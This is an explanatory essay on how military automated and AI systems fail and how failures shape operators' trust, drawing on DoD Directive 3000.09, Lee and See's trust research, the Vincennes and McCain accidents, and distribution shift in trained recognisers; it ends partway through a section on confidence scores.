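# How Military AI Systems Fail and How Failures Erode Operators' Trust

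## What counts as a failure, and what it means to trust a machine

Armed forces use machines to detect threats, select targets, fire weapons and advise commanders. Some of these machines use artificial intelligence, though many older ones do not. All of them sometimes fail. A failure can kill people or lose a fight. It can also change how much soldiers and commanders rely on the machine afterwards, sometimes even when nobody was harmed. Two fields are relevant to that change: safety engineering, which studies how machines fail, and human factors research, which studies the people who work with them.

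### Three kinds of system, and what the operator does with each

Rule-based automatic weapons came first. Programmers write down the conditions for firing (an object closing on the ship, above a certain speed, inside a certain distance), and the weapon fires when a radar track meets them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, works this way. The Patriot, a ground-based missile system for air defence, mostly does too. Neither counts as AI in today's sense, because engineers wrote the rules by hand. The operator, meaning the person who uses or supervises the system during a mission, makes most of the decisions beforehand, such as which mode to switch on and which sector to cover. While the weapon runs, the operator monitors it on a screen and can order it to stop, but may have only a few seconds to do so. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory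 control.

Object-recognition models are AI in today's sense of the term. Engineers collect labelled images (truck, tank, empty road), and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its own labels mostly match, without anyone writing down what a tank looks like. The operator is often an analyst who watches drone video on which the model has drawn boxes around objects, and accepts a box, rejects it or passes it to someone with authority to order a strike. The same sort of model can be built into the nose of a missile, in which case the operator decides before launch when and where to release it.

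Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, support military decisions but don't fire weapons. A staff officer asks one to summarise reports, compare options or draft a plan, then decides what to believe and what to check. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described a network of "AI agents" that would give commanders faster access to information while humans kept the judgement over targets. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, and developers now mostly build them around language models. Such a tool typically fails by getting a sentence wrong or leaving one out, and somebody then acts on the text.

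American policy classifies weapons differently, by whether an operator must select the targets. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the final approach.

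Autonomy in this sense does not imply AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cites a defence official as saying that not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI. A Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, is autonomous but does not use it. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a language model that drafts plans, and it may well not cover an analyst's image-recognition tool. The official American definition of failure therefore covers only some of the systems that now contribute to a decision to fire.

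### Fault, failure, malfunction, accident

A hypothetical case shows how these terms differ. An air-defence battery runs software that drops one aircraft's identification signal when two friendly aircraft fly close together. This mistake is a *fault*, a flaw in design, code, data or hardware that can cause a failure. It may have no effect for years, because pilots seldom fly that close together near the battery. When two of them eventually do, the display marks a friendly aircraft as hostile. This is a *failure*, because the system has not done what its users need. It is also a *malfunction*, because the specification (the written statement of what the system must do) required the program to label both aircraft as friendly. If the operator doubts the label and holds fire, the result is a *near miss*, a failure that could have caused harm but did not. If the battery fires and kills a pilot,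 the result is an *accident*, an unplanned event that does harm.

Faults, malfunctions, failures and accidents do not always occur together. A fault may never cause a failure because the conditions that trigger it never arise. A failure can also occur without a malfunction. For example, if a program's specification does not mention aircraft in close formation, the program can follow the specification exactly and still mislabel them. An accident can occur without a system failure, as when a soldier breaks an arm loading a launcher that works properly. A force that counts only accidents will miss most of its failures, since near misses leave no wreckage to investigate.

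### The official list of causes

The first edition of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defined a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The 2023 edition, which the administration set out to revise in 2026, keeps those words and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in comparing the two texts, leaves the list of possible causes almost unchanged. The Department offers these causes as examples ("including, but not limited to") without grouping them, so the table groups them by where the failure starts.

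| Class | Where the trouble starts | Causes on the Department's list |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | In what the specification or design asks for; every copy has the flaw | Faulty human-machine interaction; unanticipated situations on the battlefield; communications degradation, if the design has no safe way to cope with it |
| Coding error | In how the software carries out the design; every copy of that version has the flaw | Software coding errors |
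| Manufacturing fault | In the physical making of one unit or batch | No entry of its own; part of "malfunctions" |
| Malicious interference | In deliberate action by an adversary or insider | Cyber-attacks; infiltration into the industrial supply chain; jamming; spoofing; decoys; other enemy countermeasures or actions |
| Human error | In what a person does with a working system | Human error |

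Roughly half of the official list concerns what an enemy might do, including jamming (drowning a signal in noise), spoofing (feeding the receiver a false signal), and using decoys (objects that look like targets). Design defects have no entry under that name, and the nearest entries describe the situation in which a defect comes to light. The "malfunctions" entry is awkward because malfunctions result from bad parts or coding errors, and coding errors are also on the list.

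The classes overlap, sometimes in ways that matter to investigators. If an enemy agent gets a doctored chip into a factory, the result is a manufacturing fault caused by malicious interference, and an engineer who has only the chip may not be able to tell whether the fault was deliberate. A decoy succeeds because the sensor cannot distinguish it from the real thing, so the enemy's action and the designer's omission both contribute to the failure. Lost communications look much the same whether a jammer or a mountain is responsible. Failures in models that learn from data are the hardest to classify. A recogniser may mislabel snow-covered vehicles because its training images had no snow, even though its code contains no errors. This flaw is best classed as a design defect, since every copy of the model has it.

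Sorting failures by cause gives a first idea of how widely, and for how long, each one should lower trust. A design defect is a reason to doubt every copy of the system in the conditions that trigger it. A coding error is a reason to doubt every copy until a corrected version arrives. A cracked part in one launcher is no reason to doubt launchers from other batches. If enemy interference caused the failure, doubt should last as long as the enemy can keep interfering.

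Because the official definition of a failure includes the word "perceived", a working radar counts as a failure if its crew believes it has broken. This is strange from an engineering standpoint, but it makes sense for studying trust, since the crew may switch the radar off whether or not it works.

The directive exists to prevent one particular result of failure, the *unintended engagement*. In 2012 the Department defined this as a use of force that damaged people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 text also counts commanders' intentions and no longer requires damage, so a missile launched at an airliner qualifies even if it misses. Both editions include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement allow. (Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, and on whose authority, troops may use force.) The Patriot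 shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 qualify under either edition.

The 2023 edition also explains that "minimizing" failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, so a weapon that never fired would not count as a success. Even so, the definition emphasizes weapons that shoot at the wrong thing. A gun that fails to fire at an incoming missile has engaged nobody, so only the phrase about mission objectives covers that failure. The gun's crew would probably consider it at least as serious as a wrong shot.

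### Did the system fail if it met its specification?

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's combat system was correctly recording the airliner's climb. The system did everything its specification required, but the trained crew misread its data. Does this count as a failure of the system?

On the narrow view, a machine fails only when it departs from its specification, so this one did not fail. The blame falls on the crew and perhaps on those who trained it. The manufacturer has met its contract, the remedy is training or discipline, and nobody has a reason to change the display. This view has two merits. Anyone can compare what a machine did with what the specification required, and the maker does not have to answer for every misuse of its product.

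Under a broad definition, the system failed, because the crew needed one that would let people under great stress tell an airliner from an attacker, and did not have it. The officials who wrote the requirements, the engineers who laid out the screen and the testers who tried it only on calm crews then share the blame. The crew can also share it, because the directive requires people who operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care, and a poor display and a careless operator can both have contributed to the same death.

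The Department's wording favours the broad answer but doesn't settle the matter. "As intended or designed" sets two standards, and a system can match its design and still fall short of what its users intended. The list of causes also includes human error, and if an operator's mistake can cause a system failure, "system" presumably covers more than hardware and software. The wording could still fit the narrow answer if "intended functionality" means whatever the designers intended, and human error is listed because people sometimes break machines or set them up wrongly. But on that reading, "faulty human-machine interaction" refers to very little.

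The narrow answer also has a more practical problem. The directive requires interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and give transparent feedback on the system's status. A display that trained operators keep misreading under realistic conditions may meet the contractor's specification and still breach the Department's policy.

The broad definition of failure is also vulnerable to hindsight. After any disaster, someone can name something the users needed but lacked, and if that is enough, every bad outcome counts as a system failure. One way to limit the definition is to ask whether other trained crews would have made the same mistake with the same display under the same pressure. The fault probably lies with the display if many would have, and with the crew if hardly any would.

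The narrow answer has a different problem with trained models. The specification for a recogniser often amounts to a score, say 95 per cent correct labels on a set of test images. A model that meets the score is still within specification when it labels a school bus as a missile launcher, because the score allows 5 errors in every 100 images. Read strictly, the narrow answer would count only a drop in the average as a failure, and never a single wrong label, however many people died because of it.

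The broad sense of failure is more useful for studying trust, because operators do not check a system's specification before deciding whether to believe what it shows them. The narrow sense is already called malfunction.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a weapon or a warning system, trust is the operator's expectation that the system will do what is needed when the operator depends on it. *Reliance* is what the operator does, whether that is following the system, checking it, overriding it or switching it off.

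Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Some define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload, operators' confidence in their own skill and, in a military unit, orders and doctrine (the force's official principles for how it fights and uses its systems). An operator ordered to leave a weapon in automatic mode relies on it whether or not he or she trusts it. Usage logs are therefore weak evidence of whether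 operators trust a system.

*Trustworthiness* is how well a machine actually performs in the conditions where it is used. The definition includes the conditions because many systems are brittle, performing well in expected conditions and very badly in unusual ones. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the machine's trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds trustworthiness, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and a systematic review by Mehrotra et al. (2024) includes "warranted trust", "justified trust" and "appropriate reliance" among its keywords.

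Trust can be miscalibrated in subtler ways than being too high or too low. Lee and See use *resolution* to mean how closely differences in trust match differences in capability. An operator whose trust has poor resolution trusts an excellent radar and a mediocre one about equally. *Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. If a battery tracks missiles very well but identifies aircraft badly, an operator whose trust is specific will believe its tracks and question its identifications. An operator with one overall opinion of the battery may stop believing its tracks as well after a single false identification.

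A trusting disposition is also not the same as overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on people who had scored high or low on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and the low scorers 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

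Lee and See distinguish three kinds of evidence on which people base their trust in automation: *performance* (what the automation does and how reliably), *process* (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and *purpose* (why its designers built it and whether this use fits). Trust based on several of these tends to be robust, while trust based on only one can be volatile. If this holds for weapons, trust in trained models would probably be more volatile than trust in systems with simple rules. An instructor can explain the firing rules of an automatic gun in an afternoon. An image recogniser has no such rules to explain, so its operators must rely largely on its record, and one surprising error damages the main basis for their trust.

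### Misuse, disuse, and when lost trust is a correction

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two kinds of bad reliance their usual names, *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the machine poorly or make bad decisions. It includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In Lee and See's example, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley add *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people left supervising it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

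False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning system catches 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and raises a false alarm for only 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one aircraft in a thousand is hostile. Out of 100,000 aircraft, the system flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its 1,098 alarms are real. Operators who learn from experience that most alarms are false are correct, but they may then ignore a real one.

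Whether a loss of trust does good or harm depends on what the system would have got right. The table treats reliance as a yes-or-no choice. Lee and See do the same but acknowledge that this is a simplification, since an operator can also check the system's output, or use one mode and not another.

| | Operator relies on the system | Operator does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | The system helps as its designers meant it to | Disuse: the operator loses a correct warning or a good shot |
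| **System is wrong** | The error passes through to the outcome; misuse, if the operator had reason to doubt | The operator stops the error |

When operators lose trust, they tend to move from relying on the system (left column) to not relying on it (right column). This corrects an error and may save lives when the system is wrong (bottom row), but it loses the benefit of the system when it is right (top row). The operator cannot tell at the time which row applies, so switching off a system may turn out to be prudent or disastrous. A single event is therefore poor evidence of whether someone's trust was well calibrated. An operator who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes follow it into an error, and that alone is not misuse.

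A fairer test is whether following the system is a better habit than disregarding it. Let *p* be the probability that the system's output is right in the present conditions, *M* the harm from following it when it is wrong, and *D* the harm from disregarding it when it is right. The average harm is (1 − *p*)*M* from following and *pD* from disregarding, so following is the better habit when *D*/*M* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the alarms above, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 999/99, or about 10. If the response to an alarm is to take shelter, a false alarm wastes some minutes and a missed attack may kill the whole crew, so the crew should go on responding even though nine alarms in ten are false. If the response is to fire, acting on a false alarm may bring down an airliner, so the same alarm that justifies taking shelter is not enough by itself to justify firing.

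A failure justifies a change in reliance to the extent that it improves the operator's estimate of *p*. Suppose a missile battery misidentifies a friendly aircraft because of a design defect. Crews of every other battery of that type now have reason to lower their estimate of *p* when friendly aircraft are nearby, and a crew that starts checking identifications by radio has corrected its trust. If the cause was a damaged cable in that one battery, *p* for the others is unchanged unless their cables are suspect too. Crews who switch off their own batteries when they hear the news lose protection without gaining anything.

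## Design defects in requirements and displays

Some design defects make crew errors likely even when the software runs exactly as coded. Written requirements can leave out something the crew will need, and tests against those requirements won't reveal the gap. A system can also have the right information but show it in a form that people misread under pressure. Two naval accidents illustrate these problems, though neither involved AI in today's sense. The cruiser USS Vincennes used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and aims missiles by hand-written rules. The destroyer USS John S. McCain had touch-screen controls for its rudder and engines.

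### The Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft share. Seven minutes later the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The best evidence about those minutes is the ship's computer tapes, which naval engineers analysed for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). They recorded the aircraft at 7,000 feet when it was 29 nautical miles from the ship, at 9,200 feet at 22 miles and at 11,230 feet at 16 miles. It was still climbing, at 13,500 feet, when the first missile struck. Yet several crew members remembered a descent, and the captain heard reports of falling altitude in the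 last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

Four large screens gave the captain and his senior officers a shared picture of the battle, with a symbol for each ship and aircraft, but could not show altitude in real time. Officers had to read altitude from a console readout, which listed it with the aircraft's track number, position, course, speed, bearing and range. The readout did not show whether the altitude was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare it with an earlier figure from memory, while the range on the same readout dropped by five or six miles a minute. The investigators thought it "entirely possible" that the operator who announced the descent had called out ranges that others took for altitudes, or had mixed up the two numbers himself.

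The crew had also mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the equipment probably misled them here too. Aircraft transponders answer coded radio queries, and a Mode II answer indicates a military aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his equipment accepted answers stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move that area by hand. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The tapes show that the airliner sent only Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Investigators inferred that the Mode II signal came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, and the atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship.

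The investigators concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". They also asked the Navy to reconsider the design of the large screens so that officers could display altitude on them, and to look for a way to make the query area follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These requests imply that the design, though it worked, fell short of what the crew needed.

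More than ten years earlier, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had asked for something similar. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system and worked for RCA in the mid-1970s. He described the dispute to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how software contributes to military accidents. Jaffe wanted an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. His managers reasonably objected that display space was short, that another figure might overload the operator, and that the radar's beam was so wide vertically that the calculated rate could be unreliable. But his supervisor ended the argument by saying that the Navy had never requested such an indicator. A contractor that builds to a written specification has little reason to supply what the customer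 left out. According to Jaffe, the officers who commented for the Navy were senior members of the project office who had never operated such systems.

### A later reconstruction: the track numbers

*Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (Dotterway, 1992), as cited by Ding, offers a different explanation of the reported descent. Radar systems give each aircraft they follow a track number. The Vincennes first listed the airliner as 4474, and then its computer apparently adopted 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had entered for the same aircraft. In Dotterway's reconstruction, 4474 then passed to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received the falling altitude of that aircraft instead of the airliner's altitude.

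The crew of the Vincennes may have been misled about an airliner's altitude after the ship's computer changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. Tapes show that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds in the last minutes before the launch, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. The airliner was then at roughly 9,000 to 10,000 feet, so anyone who read the other aircraft's altitude and then the airliner's would have seen a drop. Whether anyone did is unknown, and the engineers could not recover what the captain and his two senior officers had called up on their own consoles. The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not quite answer a theory about 4474. Roberts and Dotterway (1995) are cautious in *The Vincennes Incident*, asking how far the switched numbers "could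 have been a factor". Dotterway had no new recordings and worked from the unclassified report and transcripts of Senate hearings. The renumbering is well supported, but its effect on the crew is unproved. If it did mislead them, the defect was that the computer changed a number without alerting the people using it.

A better altitude display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that the reports of a descent settled the captain's decision, given the other signs of an attack. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last such report might have been pivotal.

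The evidence on how to divide responsibility between the crew and the display is also mixed. Besides the operator who reported the descent, three others on watch believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. Another officer saw it slowly rising and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft no threat, but his ship was 18 miles away, had no Aegis display and was not in a gunfight. No other crew faced the same display under the same pressure, so nobody can say how many crews would have made the same mistake.

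### The McCain: steering that moved to another station

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S McCain turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's crew and injured 48, according to the Naval Safety Command's *TDINSH USS John S McCain Collision 21Aug17*.

About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the steering to a backup mode, which removed safeguards and let other stations on the ship take control. Ding reports that he had grown used to this mode, partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated functions during sea trials, and two other captains had advised him to use it. At 5:19 he noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold course and adjust speed at the same time. He ordered the watch team to split the two jobs, according to the Navy report quoted in Paradies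 (2017), *Human Factors Issue in USS John S McCain Crash Not Specifically Identified*. The helmsman was supposed to keep the steering, but it unintentionally moved to the neighbouring station, called the lee helm, as well. The helmsman believed that the steering had failed, and crew members at several stations tried to take over. According to Gizmodo, control passed from the lee helm to a station at the stern, then to the helm and back to the stern, and the crew were also confused about which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. The ship hit the tanker at about 5:24.

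The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the helmsman's apparent loss of steering was this unintended transfer. A mechanical lever shows its position and the person moving it can feel it move, but the touch screen gave neither kind of feedback. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reprints the finding that the design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The NTSB, as quoted by Naval Technology, also criticised the training for not ensuring that the crew could do basic tasks such as transferring steering between stations.

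The case for a design defect is stronger here than for the Vincennes because it rests on an independent agency's findings and because other crews had trouble with the same kind of controls. Operators told the Navy's investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to interpret.

### Three explanations

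Ding tests his own explanation of such accidents against two older ones. The first is normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. In Ding's summary, its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers and operators do not foresee.
2. In a tightly coupled system, a small mishap escalates before people can stop it.
3. Tight coupling calls for central authority, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.
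4. No organisation can fully satisfy both demands, so accidents in systems of this kind are unavoidable.

If Perrow's theory is right, novel and unexpected combinations of events should precede accidents. The Vincennes case partly fits this. Aegis was among the most complicated weapon systems of its day, and the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The track-number episode, if it misled the crew, is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. But Ding points out that specialists already knew the risks of automatic renumbering, and people can misread a column of figures without any unexpected interaction. On the McCain, different stations could control different propellers, which added complexity, and a busy strait left little room for error. But the touch screens went against principles held by the Navy's own human factors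 engineers, so the trouble they caused was predictable. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can count any accident as evidence for it and attribute any long safe period to luck.

Researchers on *high reliability organisations* are more hopeful:

1. Some organisations, including the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines, have run complex and dangerous technology with excellent safety records.
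2. They manage this by deferring to experienced operators, learning from failures, and moving authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires.
3. An organisation with these habits can therefore prevent accidents, even with hazardous systems.

On this view, accidents should happen where crews are inexperienced, badly trained or slow to learn. The Vincennes had missed two exercises for Middle East duty because it deployed early, and the officer coordinating its air defence had not completed the qualification for that post, but the official investigators judged the ship adequately trained. The McCain fits better, because its crew was poorly trained on the system and the NTSB described the people on the bridge as "acutely fatigued". But it is a problem for the second premise, that safety comes partly from experienced operators being free to bypass procedures. The captain's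 habit of using the backup mode was a bypass of this kind, and it removed the safeguard that his crew needed. Good habits also cannot supply an indicator that the designers left off the console, although they may help a crew manage without it.

Ding's own explanation, which he calls *software development lifecycle theory*, starts years earlier, with how the military buys software. Under the *waterfall* method, officials and contractors write the requirements, and then the contractor designs, builds, tests and delivers the system in fixed stages. Operators give most of their feedback during testing, when a change to the basic concept would mean reworking every earlier stage. RCA developed Aegis this way. Jaffe recalls that the company sent the Navy a requirements document and got a single meeting of a few hours in response. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, tested an early Patriot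 control panel and says an insect landing on it could have changed the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway, having already paid for it.

The argument has four steps:

1. Most decisions that affect safety come early, when people settle what the system must do. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that put the share at 70 to 90 per cent for the concept stage.
2. Under the waterfall method, operators have little influence at that stage.
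3. By the time they find problems, fixing the design is too slow and expensive.
4. Hazards that the developers could have removed therefore reach the field, and crews have to cope with them.

Accidents should then trace back to hazards that somebody knew about or could have found by asking operators, as with the Patriot timing error of 1991, which specialists had identified before it led to deaths. Projects that consult operators throughout should have fewer such accidents. The McCain accident fits this pattern closely. The Navy announced the contract for the navigation system in 2008 and did not consult its own human factors experts when it modernised the controls. Some of Ding's evidence on the Vincennes was not influenced by hindsight, because government auditors finished their interviews about Aegis testing months before the shootdown. They found that crews in sea trials could work out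 the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks, so the trials were unlikely to reveal how people would read the display when surprised.

Jaffe's story fits Ding's theory less neatly than Ding suggests. Jaffe was in effect an experienced operator, having used similar equipment in a war, and he worked at RCA and spoke up while the design was still open, but the company turned him down. Consulting operators sooner would not have helped unless one of them had the authority to change the specification. Ding could reply that Jaffe was an employee and that the customer's own operators had no such voice, but that would make the theory at least as much about who has power over the requirements as about when operators are consulted.

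The evidence for the theory is also thin. Ding uses four cases, all American, partly because he could get interviews and archives for them. Besides the Vincennes and the McCain, they are the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and one success, the Kessel Run planning software that the Air Force used for 17 days in the Kabul airlift of 2021. He chose accidents that other scholars had explained by the rival theories, which makes the test harder for his own. But he describes the waterfall method as typical of military software. If most systems went through it, including those that never had a serious accident, the method alone cannot explain why these systems failed. A stronger test would compare accident rates among similar systems developed in different ways. Ding expects such long-term comparisons to become easier as major systems, including Aegis, move to continuous development.

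Some project managers in the Department of Defense believe that the waterfall method's strict requirements make systems safer. Ding rejects this as a general rule, though he allows that nuclear command and control may need a full specification. He does not try to replace the two older theories. In his account, poor development can explain why a system is so complex or why a good crew cannot run it safely. The two naval cases support this modest claim fairly well, but they do not show that the buying process mattered more than the training on the McCain or the gunfight involving the Vincennes.

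### Why operators get the blame

Operators are usually the last people to act before an accident, and investigators can often establish exactly what they did. The Vincennes's tapes recorded button presses at many of the consoles. No comparable record exists of the argument over the altitude indicator, and Ding's account of it depends on a 2023 interview in which one engineer recalled events from the 1970s.

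Ding, drawing on an interview with C. W. Johnson, who wrote a handbook on military accidents, writes that boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process because the military operators who staff them do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. In the 153 pages of the Vincennes report, he counted more than 70 references to the captain and none to RCA. The count is slightly unfair, since the investigators did recommend changes to the display, but they did not ask how it came to be that way. They attributed the misreading to stress and "scenario fulfillment", a tendency to distort what one sees until it matches what one expects. They suggested studying whether the Navy should draw up a psychological profile for people who work with such systems. Ding cites later analysts who put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. Both explanations may be right, because a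 person who expects an attack is more likely to misread a confusing display.

Blame in the Vincennes case did not lead to punishment. The investigators found no culpable conduct, Crowe held Iran principally responsible, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the air-warfare adviser. By contrast, the Navy brought charges against the McCain's captain that included negligent homicide, as Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reported, and he pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, according to Professional Mariner. ProPublica's *The Navy installed touch-screen steering systems to save money* (2019) found that the Navy had pursued charges against two men even as its own investigators were learning how large a part the design had played. Ding adds that nobody responsible for developing the software was held to account. Even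 the NTSB, which criticised the touch screens, titled its announcement *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight Led to Fatal Ship Collision*.

Blaming the operator is a limited remedy for a design defect, because replacing one captain leaves the same controls on every other ship that has them. Endsley (2019), testifying to Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, called the emphasis on blaming the pilot "misplaced" and warned against over-reliance on training, because complex designs and unclear displays make human error much more likely. There is still a case for holding operators responsible, since the captain chose the backup mode and a navy that blamed the display for every error would have less reason to train anyone.

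The effect on trust in the institution is harder to document than the blame itself. Operators depend on the machine and on the people who specify it, test it and judge operators when it fails. Blaming operators for a design defect may well damage their trust in both, since Lee and See describe the designers' purpose as one of three bases of trust. A sailor who sees a captain prosecuted after an accident with controls that many crews disliked may reasonably expect the same treatment. That sailor's safest course is to keep quiet about slips and near misses and work around the problem privately, for example by disabling the screen. The Navy then loses the reports that would have revealed the defect.

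When the Navy surveyed its crews after the USS McCain collision, the request for usable throttles was "the number-one feedback from the fleet", Rear Admiral Bill Galinis said in the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers in wake of USS McCain accident report*. Galinis conceded that the Navy had made the controls "overly complex", and the Navy announced that it would start returning mechanical controls to its destroyers in 2020. Ding sees no evidence that operators will have a say in the redesign. That seems too harsh, since the crews' answers helped bring the throttles back, but a survey after ten deaths is no substitute for consulting operators when the requirements are first written. Sailors would have some evidence for concluding that the Navy listens mainly after a fatal accident, and those who did would have little reason to report the next confusing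 control.

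## Failures of models that learn from data

Today's military AI includes trained models that label objects in drone video and language models that summarise intelligence. These models can produce wrong answers even when their code contains no errors, whereas the computer aboard the Vincennes held the airliner's correct altitude and people misread it. The models' errors often occur because the examples they learned from do not match the work users give them.

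### How a model fails without a bug

Suppose engineers want a model that sorts vehicles into tanks, trucks and cars. They collect 100,000 labelled images and set 10,000 aside for testing. For each remaining image, the training program computes a score for every label, compares the scores with the correct answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the correct label would score higher. It repeats this many times. The trained model then labels 95 per cent of the test images correctly. Even if that result is sound, it measures the model's accuracy only on images like those the engineers collected.

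The training data may be unrepresentative. If the engineers photographed most of the tanks on a muddy range and most of the trucks on tarmac, the model may learn to tell mud from tarmac, because the ground predicts the label about as well as the vehicle does. The test won't reveal this, since the test images come from the same two places. Data also go out of date as armies repaint their vehicles, add armour and drive captured ones. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model labels an ally's Soviet-era T-72 tank hostile with 89 per cent confidence, because the tank resembles the enemy vehicles in the training data.

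*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases in a model's training data and the mix in use. It can make a model brittle. Suppose a recogniser mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles in clear weather and 60 per cent in snow. If 1 per cent of the test images contain snow, the error rate in the test is (0.99 × 2) + (0.01 × 60), or about 2.6 per cent. In a winter campaign where 80 per cent of the images contain snow, the same model's error rate is (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 60), or about 48 per cent.

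Some shift is probably unavoidable in war. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and check a system. An enemy can also widen the gap on purpose by crafting inputs that fool the model.

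A model can also fail because its training objective differs from what its users want. Training usually penalises every wrong label equally, but for a commander, mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher is far worse than mistaking one type of truck for another. If 50 of 10,000 test images show ambulances, a model that labels all 50 as launchers and gets everything else right is still 99.5 per cent accurate. Engineers can give the worst mistakes more weight in training, but they then have to decide in advance how bad each mistake is, and the answer may change from one mission to the next.

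### When confidence does not match accuracy

Recognisers usually report a confidence figure with each label. In a common design, the model computes a raw score *s* for each possible label, and the program converts each score into a percentage by dividing its *e*^*s* by the sum of *e*^*s* for all the labels. If a vehicle scores 4 as a tank, 1 as a truck and 0 as a car, the confidence in "tank" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 94 per cent.

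The percentages must add up to 100 across the labels the model can assign. A combine harvester fits none of these three labels but will still get one, and if its outline produces the same scores, the screen will show a tank at 94 per cent. The figure measures how far one label outscored the others. Small Wars Journal makes the same point about a hypothetical T-72, whose 89 per cent expresses the model's certainty and does not guarantee that the label is right.

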